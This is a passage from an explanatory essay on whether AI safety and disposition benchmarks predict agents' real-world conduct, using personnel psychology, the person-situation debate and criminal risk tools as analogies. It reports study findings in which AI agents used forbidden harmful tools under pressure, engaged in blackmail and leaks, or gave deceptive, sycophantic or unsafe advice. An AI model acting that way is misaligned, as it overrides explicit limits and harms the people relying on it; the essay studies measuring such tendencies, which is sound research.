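| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Capability predicted task success fairly well, and Wang and colleagues detected no improvement in prediction from adding any of the safety scores. There is no obvious reason why a test of resistance to harmful requests should predict whether an agent handles a refund correctly, so this result doesn't count against the benchmarks. More capable models tended to behave worse on blackmail and leaks, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models. A capability score can therefore be a good baseline for one kind of conduct and nearly useless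 for another.

The only clear increment was AgentHarm's adjusted correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, based on 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure how far a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result is good evidence that they measure something in common. It is not evidence that AgentHarm predicts safety in general, and AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

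Some AgentHarm scores may also still reflect capability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, and the second-lowest GPQA score. To test for this, the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with the rate at which models refused the tasks, as judged by a different grader. The adjusted correlation fell only slightly, to 0.67, so incompetence probably explains little of it.

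### Too few models

The other adjusted correlations in the table could be zero or fairly large, because 18 models are too few to tell. With that sample, Wang and colleagues had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40 (a statistical power of about 0.35). For them to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, it would have to be at least 0.62, a level that hardly any test in personnel selection reaches. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with the same probability would take about 85 independent models.

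Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the R-Judge and AgentHarm safety scores when they had tested seven models, but 0.02 with 18 models. Among the first seven, models that correctly recognised safe records as safe tended to complete more of the harmful tasks, which could easily have been explained as a difference between permissive models and cautious ones that object to everything.

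The researchers then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of these sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A sample of seven will often produce correlations of that size even if the two scores are unrelated, and only those beyond about 0.75 would be statistically significant. The correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records that a model recognised in R-Judge also shrank, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20.

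The sample effectively has fewer than 18 independent data points, because models from the same company often behave alike. Leaving out a single company moved the correlation from 0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39, depending on which one was left out.

### Independence from capability is not validity

Even if a safety score that tracks capability is suspect, a score unrelated to capability does not necessarily measure a disposition. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to separate disposition from capability. An agent gets a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden, and its instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or the company's finances. The score is the percentage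 of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

In Sehwag and colleagues' test, using the forbidden tool takes no special skill, so the choice should depend mainly on the agent's disposition. Scores for 12 models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They correlated only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is largely separate from this disposition, but 12 models are too few to establish that, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64.

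Even a correlation of exactly zero with capability would not show that the disposition test is valid, since random numbers don't correlate with capability either. If r₁₂ is zero and capability has a validity of 0.60, the formula gives an R of 0.67 when the disposition test has a validity of 0.30, but only 0.60 when it has no validity. Only a comparison with the criterion can distinguish these two cases.

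When PropensityBench gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the same functions and warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while o3-mini's rose from 33.2% to 50.8%. O4-mini therefore looks safer than o3-mini under the original names but less safe under the harmless-sounding ones. A company choosing between them would need to know which version of the test better predicts behavior in deployment, and the correlation with LMArena ratings doesn't show that.

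R-Judge has a similar problem. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores, while their accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. A model could get a perfect score on the second measure by calling every record safe, even though that measure looks more independent of capability. On the benchmark's official score, a model that labelled every record unsafe would earn 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

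Researchers can partly check a disposition test without a criterion by seeing whether it agrees with other tests of the same disposition. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues reported results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were suitable for the main analysis. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", ranked models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label agreed less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks were often near zero or negative. Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

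The safety benchmarks may be sound even though they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not occur together. "Bias" may likewise cover several tendencies that vary independently, so a buyer who sees only the label can't assume that two bias scores are interchangeable.

Benchmarks can also agree because they are scored the same way. Those that shared a scoring format agreed more than those that measured the same concept, and agreement was strongest among those in which a language model graded free-form answers. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both use such graders, so the shared format may explain some of their 0.72 agreement.

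An apparent increment can also be misleading if the baseline measures capability poorly. Suppose the "disposition" test is actually a second capability test. Each test correlates 0.80 with true capability, which in turn correlates 0.60 with the criterion. Each test then has a validity of 0.48, and the two tests correlate 0.64. Combining them gives an R of 0.53, so the "disposition" test adds 0.05 without measuring any disposition. The risk is greater when the baseline covers only static knowledge and the criterion involves using tools over many steps.

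In the hypothetical bargaining study, comparing deployments of the same model version holds capability constant without measuring it precisely. About 20 deployments share each version. A capability benchmark run once per version gives all 20 the same score, so it can't predict which of them will break more agreements. If scores on the bargaining games do predict this, they add information that the benchmark can't supply. With only ten versions, it is much harder to establish whether the games also add information when a company is choosing between versions.

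## How much situations limit prediction from traits

A disposition test is useful only if the tendency it measures carries over from the test to the job. Psychologists argued for decades about how often this happens in people. Their dispute, called the person-situation debate, was about whether behaviour depends more on lasting traits or on immediate circumstances.

### Mischel's argument against broad traits

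The psychologist Walter Mischel set off the debate in 1968 with the book *Personality and Assessment*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- If people have broad traits such as honesty, those who are more honest than others in one situation should also be more honest in the next.
- When researchers observe the same people in two different situations, the correlation is usually low.
- Questionnaires do little better. Their correlations with actual behaviour mostly lie between 0.20 and 0.30, and rarely go higher.
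- A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, and much of the rest must depend on the situation.
- Knowing someone's traits therefore reveals little about what they will do in a particular situation.

In a later account, Mischel wrote that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

Some of the strongest evidence against traits dates from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their results in athletic contests or keep coins that belonged to a puzzle. Hartshorne and May recorded what the children did, so a bad questionnaire can't explain the results. The correlation between any two of these measures was typically only about 0.2. According to Macmillan's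 textbook chapter *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child cheated on a test was almost no use in predicting whether the child would steal money. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits that children learn in particular situations.

### Averaging over many acts

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a very unreliable measure of a person, like an exam with only one question. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. Records from one day predicted those from another poorly, but averages over a couple of weeks agreed well with each other.

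The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k acts when single acts correlate at r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single acts correlate at only 0.15, the reliability of a 20-act average is

20 × 0.15 / (1 + 19 × 0.15) = 0.78

The averages of two separate sets of 20 acts would therefore correlate at 0.78. Children can have large, stable differences in average honesty even when correlations are as low as Hartshorne and May's.

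Mischel and Philip Peake objected that it matters which behaviours are averaged. They measured conscientious behaviour in college students, such as arriving on time and keeping neat notes. After averaging over repeated occasions, the same kind of behaviour was quite stable over time, with correlations of about 0.65, but different kinds correlated with each other at only about 0.13. Repeating one situation mostly improves the measurement of behaviour in that situation. In the hypothetical bargaining test, each agent plays 100 games against the same scripted opponent, so the score could be very reliable and still poorly predict how agents treat a supplier who is late or rude. The tester should vary the opponents and the temptations, even if this makes the games correlate less.

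Averaging also does little to predict one particular act. The correlation between a 20-act average and a single new act is

√(0.78 × 0.15) = 0.34

This correlation of 0.34 is higher than the 0.15 from one earlier act, but even an average of infinitely many acts would reach only √0.15 = 0.39. Averaging evens out the circumstances that affected the earlier acts, but circumstances still affect the new act. The correlation is lower still if the act is rare and the record shows only whether it happened. For an act that occurs in 1% of cases, 0.34 falls to about 0.09, assuming that a normally distributed tendency underlies the act.

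Whether Epstein's reply helps therefore depends on the criterion. A supervisor's rating sums up months of work, so it is already something like an average. A violent crime or a catastrophic failure by an AI agent is one event, so Mischel's pessimism about predicting single acts still largely applies.

### Other replies to Mischel

David Funder and Daniel Ozer questioned the inference that if traits explain little of people's behavior, situations must explain the rest. In 1983 they converted the results of some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations. One was Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Another showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when other onlookers are present. The correlations ranged from about 0.36 to 0.42, not much above the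 upper limit Mischel had given for correlations between traits and behavior.

The comparison between traits and situations is rough, because the size of a situational effect depends on how extreme the experimenters made the conditions. But it shows that if a correlation of 0.30 discredits traits, one of 0.40 is also unimpressive for situations. Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error or chance, and some comes from people reacting differently to the same situation.

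Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later built a new theory around those different reactions. They and their colleagues recorded how each child at a summer camp behaved when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, though one lashed out mainly at adults and the other mainly at other children. These "if-then" patterns were fairly stable, so part of what looked like inconsistency was a lasting characteristic of the child.

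William Fleeson reconciled the two sides in 2001 by treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. Participants reported several times a day how they had just been behaving. Most of them acted in both introverted and extraverted ways within a couple of weeks, but each person's average hardly changed. A trait score can therefore predict someone's average behaviour well, but it predicts their behaviour at any given moment badly.

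If-then patterns matter more to a tester, because a single score doesn't show them. Suppose the bargaining tester divides the 100 games into four kinds of 25. Agent A breaks ten agreements, all in games where the opponent delivers late. Agent B also breaks ten, all in games where its instructions mention a quarterly profit target. Both agents score 90%, but a company whose suppliers are often late should choose B. Scoring each kind of game separately gives less precise estimates. With only 25 games of each kind, A's 40% rate of broken agreements has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

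### Situation strength

Mischel also suggested that traits should matter least when situational strength is high, meaning that a situation's cues and incentives push everyone strongly toward the same behaviour. Dalal, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Dissecting Situational Strength*, give the example of traffic lights. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, whatever their personality. At a yellow light, daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake, so behaviour reveals more about the driver.

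At work, they divide situation strength into four parts:

- Clarity: how easy it is to know what the job requires
- Consistency: whether instructions from different sources agree
- Constraints: how far rules, supervisors or monitoring limit what a worker can do
- Consequences: how much a worker's decisions matter to anyone

Evidence from job performance mostly supports the idea that traits predict behavior less well in strong situations. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, estimated that the uncorrected correlation between conscientiousness and performance rises from 0.09 in the strongest occupations to 0.23 in the weakest. Operating nuclear equipment is a strong occupation, for example, and writing poetry is a weak one. These correlations are predictions from a statistical model fitted across occupations,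 so they don't show what would happen if one employer tightened its rules.

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, examined two kinds of situational strength, limited freedom to decide how to work and high stakes. All of the Big Five traits predicted performance better in jobs that gave people more of this freedom. High stakes, such as responsibility for other people's safety, weakened prediction only for agreeableness and openness. Judge and Zapata also examined whether a job calls for a particular trait. Extraversion, for instance, predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills. For every trait, such specific demands explained more of the variation in validity than general strength did, although the comparison somewhat favoured demands because it used six measures of them and only two of strength.

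Other psychologists think the field accepted the idea too easily. In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the idea to its origins and found a gap between what it claims and the evidence. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) agree that psychologists often treat it as a truism, but say many studies support it.

The results on misconduct are a better reason to doubt the theory that strong situations weaken the influence of traits. Dalal and colleagues surveyed 588 full-time workers about their personality, job and behaviour. Conscientious people reported more voluntary helpfulness, and this link was weaker in strong situations, as the theory predicts. The regression results imply a slope of roughly 0.26 where situation strength was one standard deviation below average and 0.06 where it was one above. But contrary to the theory, conscientiousness was a better predictor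 of harmful conduct, such as revealing confidential information, in strong situations than in weak ones. One possible explanation is that jobs with more rules give careless or resentful workers more rules to break. The evidence is not firm, because all the data came from the workers' own answers, but it is a reason not to assume that strict rules make dispositions irrelevant to misconduct.

### Strong situations for AI agents

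A company can make an AI agent's situation strong in most of the same ways. It can use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, to spell out which terms to accept, and it can make sure these instructions agree with what managers ask for. Tool permissions are an extreme form of constraint, since they can make it impossible for an agent to change an order. Monitoring lets staff stop a bad decision before it takes effect. Consequences are harder to reproduce because an agent has no job or wages to lose.

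Clear instructions don't always create a strong situation. In PropensityBench, every model sometimes used the forbidden tool despite a warning about the harm. Removing the tool would have prevented this.

### How consistently AI models behave

The easiest way to check a model's consistency is to give it the same task repeatedly. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports 90 trials per model on tasks from three domains, with the model's memory reset each time. Most models gave similar answers within a task. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a structured prompt made repeated answers to Korean-language scenarios about student life more uniform in 29 of 31 comparisons. But the problem Hartshorne and May found was inconsistency between situations, and a model that answers one task the same way every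 time can still behave quite differently on another.

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) compared the two kinds of consistency in 9,191 recorded attempts by six coding agents to fix software problems. It described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and the share of steps spent editing files. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of success. The consistency score is the average similarity between these profiles, where 1 means identical.

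| Agent | Repeated attempts at one task | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Llama 405B | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Llama 70B | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had too few repeated attempts for a useful comparison. The Llama agents were somewhat consistent when they repeated a task but had almost no common style across tasks. The gap between them and the Claude agents is much less certain. All the Llama agents ran inside the same supporting software, which could have caused the gap. When the researchers compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54. The models are also old, and the features describe working style, which may have little to do with honesty or caution.

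Testers might also use consistency to judge which scores to trust. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) added irrelevant material to questions and found, across 26 models, that answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. A tester could check in the same way whether agents with steadier game scores are more predictable at work, but the result may not carry over because keeping an agreement is different from answering a question correctly.

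If one broad disposition governed a model's behaviour everywhere, training that changed its behaviour in some contexts should also change it in others. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is a general judgment without figures, but it comes from a developer that wants the training to work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result from an experiment that trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI before its final stages of training. The model at first behaved worse in situations resembling the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic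 chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

Other training has carried over further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in longer test conversations. So some tendencies in models extend beyond a single test, though all of this evidence still comes from tests. Until someone has observed a model in several kinds of situation, it is reasonable to assume that its honesty consists of separate habits, as Hartshorne and May concluded about children.

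### The bargaining agents in two deployments

Suppose the 200 agents in the bargaining study each work in two roles and make 500 agreements in each. An agent's model version and general instructions about suppliers are the same in both roles, so it has one score from the games. In the open-ended role, an agent negotiates freely and can reopen orders. In the scripted role, it follows a list of permitted terms, and a person must approve most changes to an agreement. All the figures are invented.

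| | Open-ended | Scripted |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of broken agreements | 4% | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation of the rate, in percentage points | 2 | 0.4 |
| Validity of the game score | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Expected rate for an agent one standard deviation above average on the games | 3.4% | 0.44% |

In the open-ended role, the better agent is expected to break three fewer agreements out of 500 than an average one. In the scripted role, the expected difference is only 0.3 agreements, so the company gains almost nothing there by choosing agents by their scores.

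The correlation fell from 0.30 because the script shrank the part of the spread that the games predict by a factor of ten (from 0.6 points to 0.06) but the total spread by a factor of only five. If it had shrunk every difference between agents by the same factor, the correlation would not have changed. Much of the remaining spread is due to chance, because an average agent in the scripted role breaks only two or three agreements. With so few, chance alone gives its recorded rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

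In the pooled set of 400 records, the rate of broken agreements correlates at 0.77 with the role and only 0.15 with the game score. A company that wants fewer broken agreements should therefore tighten the script before it looks for a better agent. But if the work can't be scripted, the relevant correlation for the game score is 0.30.

The scripted role can also contain weak situations. If a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through an order and the list of permitted terms doesn't cover bankruptcy, the agent may have to decide for itself whether to honour the agreement. Such cases would barely affect a six-month average, so the company can't infer from a 0.5% rate how its agents will handle them. Games that include situations their rules don't cover would be better evidence.

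## Whether validity carries over to new settings

In the bargaining example, the same game score had a validity of 0.30 in one role and 0.15 in the other. If such differences are common, every company needs its own study before it can trust a test. Personnel psychologists believed for about half a century that such studies were necessary, until Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1977 that chance had produced most of the observed differences in validity.

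### Situational specificity

The older doctrine, called situational specificity, was that a test's validity depends on the particular job and workplace. Edwin Ghiselli, who compiled validity studies over several decades, found that the same type of test could predict performance well at one firm and hardly at all at another, even when the jobs looked alike. Psychologists concluded that something about each workplace caused the difference and advised employers to run a validity study at every site.

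Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) point out in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* that the doctrine's supporters never specified which features of a workplace mattered. The supporters also assumed that a local study would give the right answer for its own site, which is doubtful when the study is small.

### How much variation chance produces

Suppose a test has the same true validity, ρ, everywhere. Studies of N people will still produce different correlations, with a standard deviation of about

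(1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1)

With 68 people, a typical number for these studies at the time, and a true correlation of 0.20, the standard error of the correlation is 0.96 / √67 = 0.12. About 95% of studies will produce a correlation between −0.03 and 0.43. If 100 identical firms each ran a study, about 37 would find a statistically significant correlation and conclude that the test works, while the rest would find no clear evidence that it does.

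Schmidt and Hunter therefore subtracted the variation that chance should produce from the variation between studies. If the observed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15, their variance is 0.0225. Sampling error accounts for 0.0138 of this, or 61%, and the remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09. They also subtracted variation due to differences in criterion reliability and range restriction. They argued that if little variation remains, employers can rely on validity generalization, the claim that a test found valid in some settings is also valid in others.

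Repeated studies at a single workplace are a good check on situational specificity. If it were right, studies there with the same job, test and criterion should agree. Schmidt and colleagues cite two analyses, from 1984 and 1985, in which the results of such studies varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do. In three other projects, researchers used the same tests and criteria at many organisations and checked their data carefully. On average across these projects, results varied no more than sampling error and similar flaws would produce.

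The 1993 paper covers 32 sets of studies of clerical workers, dating from the 1920s to the 1970s. Sampling error and the other measurable flaws explained 82% of the variation on average, and the estimated standard deviation of true validity was 0.11. Schmidt and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to problems they couldn't correct, such as copying errors, and conclude that the true standard deviation is close to zero. That is plausible for tests of general abilities, but their results for typing, dictation and similar tests don't fit. For those tests, the measurable flaws explained only 33% of the variation, and the standard deviation of true validity was 0.32.

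### The 75% rule and credibility intervals

Under Schmidt and Hunter's rule of thumb, researchers should treat validity as constant if sampling error and the other measurable flaws explain at least 75% of the variance between studies. They should assume that unmeasured flaws explain the rest.

Critics objected that small studies pass this test too easily. Suppose true validity varies between workplaces, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If each study has 30 people, sampling error makes up 76% of the observed variance, so a researcher following the rule would conclude that validity is constant. With 300 people per study, that share falls to 24%, and the researcher would conclude that validity varies.

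A credibility interval is more informative because it estimates the range of true validities across settings. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the average, so true validity falls below the lower bound in about one setting in ten. A confidence interval, by contrast, expresses uncertainty about the average.

In the 2022 revision by Sackett's team, integrity tests have an average corrected validity of 0.31 for job performance, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lower bound is

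0.31 − 1.28 × 0.20 = 0.05

and the upper bound is 0.57. If true validities follow a bell curve, they are below 0.10 in about one setting in seven. An employer who knows only the average could easily be in a setting where the test is almost useless.

Credibility intervals have weaknesses too. Researchers estimate the standard deviation by subtraction, which is imprecise when there are few studies. The spread can also include differences between tests as well as between workplaces. The integrity figure combines two meta-analyses with estimates of 0.44 and 0.18, so some of its spread may come from whatever made their results differ. An employer might avoid part of the risk by choosing a questionnaire with a good record of its own.

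### Risk instruments in new countries and groups

Criminologists face the same problem when a country adopts an instrument from abroad. In the Zurich study, the VRAG's Canadian probabilities were about twice the local rates. A much larger study tested whether researchers can correct this kind of error.

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) is a free online calculator that takes 10 to 15 minutes and uses mostly routine information, such as age, earlier violent crime, employment and drug use. Its developers had data on 47,326 people released from Swedish prisons. They built the formula on some of these people and tested it on the rest, for whom its AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.76.

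*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) applied OxRec to national Dutch data on 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 on probation. The study used risk assessments from 2011 and 2012 and followed everyone for two years in the official crime registers. Among the former prisoners, 16% were convicted of a new violent offence, compared with 21% in Sweden. The AUC for violent reoffending in this group was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.70). For reoffending of any kind, and for people on probation, it was between 0.67 and 0.69.

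The original formula predicted far more offences than occurred, especially among people on probation, who reoffended least. The excess closely followed the difference in base rates between the two countries. The researchers had planned to correct the formula in steps and to stop as soon as the predictions fitted. OxRec calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

where the total adds up the person's weighted risk factors and S is the proportion of people with a total of zero who don't reoffend. Fazel and colleagues first changed S, which for violent offences by former prisoners rose from 0.68 to 0.78. They then multiplied every total by a single number, 0.76, which brings high and low risks closer together. They did not need to change the relative weights of the risk factors. The published formulas give these two-year risks of violent reoffending:

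| Weighted total | Swedish formula | Dutch formula, former prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 11% |
| 0 | 32% | 22% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |

After these changes, the number of predicted offences matched the number observed. However, the researchers checked the formula on the same people they had used to adjust it. The match therefore shows that a simple correction is enough to fit the Dutch data, but not how accurate the new formula will be for people released later.

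The original risk categories also stopped being useful, so the researchers chose new cut-offs for violent offending, 10% for medium risk and 30% for high risk. Among former prisoners above the 30% cut-off, 27% committed a new violent offence, but this group included only 12% of all those who did. The 10% cut-off flagged 91% of those who reoffended violently and 68% of those who did not. Hardly anyone on probation had a predicted risk of violence as high as 30%.

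Recalibration could not restore the AUC to 0.76, because it does not change how people are ranked. Part of the drop may come from the Dutch records, which lacked data on immigration status and severe mental disorder and recorded "drinking a lot" instead of a diagnosis. The AUCs of other instruments have fallen further in routine use. Fazel and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.60 for the HCR-20 in Belgium and Scotland and 0.55 for a psychopathy checklist among released prisoners in Belgium, compared with about 0.70 in research studies.

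Accuracy can also differ between groups within one country. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Holly Wilson and Leticia Gutierrez found that the Level of Service Inventory predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders in Canada, but less accurately than among other offenders. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court faulted the prison service for using several other instruments without checking that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

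### New tasks for AI models

An AI disposition test may have to predict behaviour on a task unlike the test, in a deployment with different software or instructions, or by a model that did not exist when researchers validated the test. A test can predict accurately in one of these cases but not in another, so each needs its own evidence.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts their performance on a different task. They had 41 models play six economic games about cooperation. Teams of agents running on the same models then shared a budget while analysing scientific data and writing reports. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Teams whose models took one standard deviation more from the pool wrote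 reports that scored 2 points lower out of 100 for accuracy, 16 lower for quality and 23 lower for completeness, after adjusting for the models' capability and their play in the other games.

The other games gave mixed results. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource predicted higher quality in one game but lower quality in a version of it where players could punish each other. Large opposite effects often appear when two predictors are highly correlated, so these may not be strong evidence about cooperation.

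The published intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as separate cases. There are only 41 models, and 11 of the predictors vary only between models. The study is good evidence that games can predict teamwork on a different task, but it doesn't show which game a buyer should rely on.

Validity seems to carry over better when the test closely resembles the task. Models' rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a set of visual tasks for agents, correlated at 0.44 to 0.67 with their rankings on three general benchmarks. For spatial planning, the correlation with an interactive test of similar skills was 0.895 across 12 models. These tests measure capabilities, and dispositions may carry over less well.

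### New deployments

A deployed agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how well benchmark rankings hold up when the scaffold changes. Their main data were 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

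V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / s + V(model × task) / t + V(other) / (s × t)]

V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × scaffold) is the variance from some models doing better with certain scaffolds, and V(model × task) is the equivalent for tasks. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain t. If V(model × scaffold) is twice V(model) and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.50 however many tasks the test includes.

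The nine benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Even adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. In the bargaining study, 1,000 games on one scaffold would therefore be a poor substitute for 100 games on each of several scaffolds.

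*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to disagree. Ndzomga used a selection of tasks to predict agents' scores on whole benchmarks, including agents whose scaffolds were left out when the tasks were selected. The best methods kept a rank correlation of at least 0.90, but they predicted scores much less accurately for new scaffolds. OxRec shows the same contrast between ranking and calibration. However, Ndzomga ranked complete agents, for which Hardy and colleagues also found high reliability. The selected tasks also counted toward the full score, which makes it easier for predictions to agree with that score.

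The choice of model can matter more than the scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Elron Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent design did.

### New models

The best evidence on new models comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026). In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, they trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as cooking. They converted the rates to positions on a bell curve and found a nearly straight-line relationship for each pair of subjects. A line fitted to four models also predicted the fifth fairly well, explaining a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe advice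 and 94% in a similar experiment on sycophancy.

One exception was OLMo 3, whose unsafe medical advice rose much less than the other models' did after training on sports advice. Training only the last few layers of a model also reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects, so a forecast can fail if a developer changes the training method. Because the experiment produced models with very different rates of misbehaviour, it probably overstates how well the forecasting method would distinguish between commercial models, which vary less.

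Tests of cooperation may need frequent revalidation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models behave increasingly alike in competitive games but still differ in how they cooperate, both between developers and between model generations.

### A proposal to rank agents by how well their rank holds up

In June 2026 Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposed that benchmarks should report "predictive validity", by which they mean the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on new material. They describe three tests, in order of difficulty:

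- Hold back some scenarios at random.
- Rank agents on all types of industrial equipment but one, then test them on the one left out.
- Reword the scenarios, rename the machines or add irrelevant details.

They argue that current rankings don't carry over reliably, and they would count rank correlations below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests as support. A correlation describes a whole group of agents, so it can't show how each one ranks. To rank agents, they suggest a score that starts with an agent's average result and subtracts points if the agent's rank changes between tests or its results vary widely between scenarios. They have not yet set the weights.

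Their main evidence is a competition with 149 registered teams, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams improved either how an agent planned industrial maintenance tasks or how it carried them out. Public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among the 20 planning entries and −0.13 among the 13 execution entries. The leading execution team's score fell from 73% in the public evaluation to 45% in the hidden one.

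Schmidt and Hunter's argument applies here too. Each phase had only 11 scenarios, so the leader's fall was a difference of three scenarios. With so few scenarios, a score's standard error can be as high as about 15 percentage points. If the teams' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between two such phases would be only about 0.3, even if nothing about the work had changed. For the execution entries, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and El Maghraoui's team call that result only suggestive. All the entries also used the same model, so the competition compared prompts and software and provides no evidence about transfer between models.

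The proposal is still useful, because a benchmark whose rankings change when the wording changes is unlikely to predict behaviour at work. But all three tests compare one set of benchmark results with another. The paper acknowledges that it has no data linking the rankings to what happens in deployment, such as how often human operators overrule an agent. Personnel psychologists would call the results of these tests evidence of reliability or generalisability, not predictive validity.

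### Using a test without a local study

A company could reasonably use a disposition test without its own study if several other companies had compared the test with recorded conduct and the lower credibility bound were high enough to be useful. Those companies' deployments should resemble its own in scaffold, instructions and type of work. If its model is new, the test should also have predicted the behaviour of models that researchers left out when they developed the scoring. Research on AI disposition tests is far from this standard, since even OpenAI's comparison with real conversations covers four releases from one company.

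Such evidence would support using the test to choose between agents. A company that also wants to know how many agreements an agent will break needs its own base rate, as the Dutch study shows. It can estimate this from a sample of its logs, without a full validation study.

A small local study should not override good evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the bargaining test has an average validity of 0.30 at 20 companies, with a standard deviation of 0.10 after subtracting sampling error. A new company then studies 68 independent deployments and finds a correlation of 0.05. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives an estimate of 0.19 for the new company. If the standard deviation between companies were 0.20 instead, results elsewhere would be a poorer guide, and the estimate would fall to 0.11.

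## How prediction changes over time and after the subject changes

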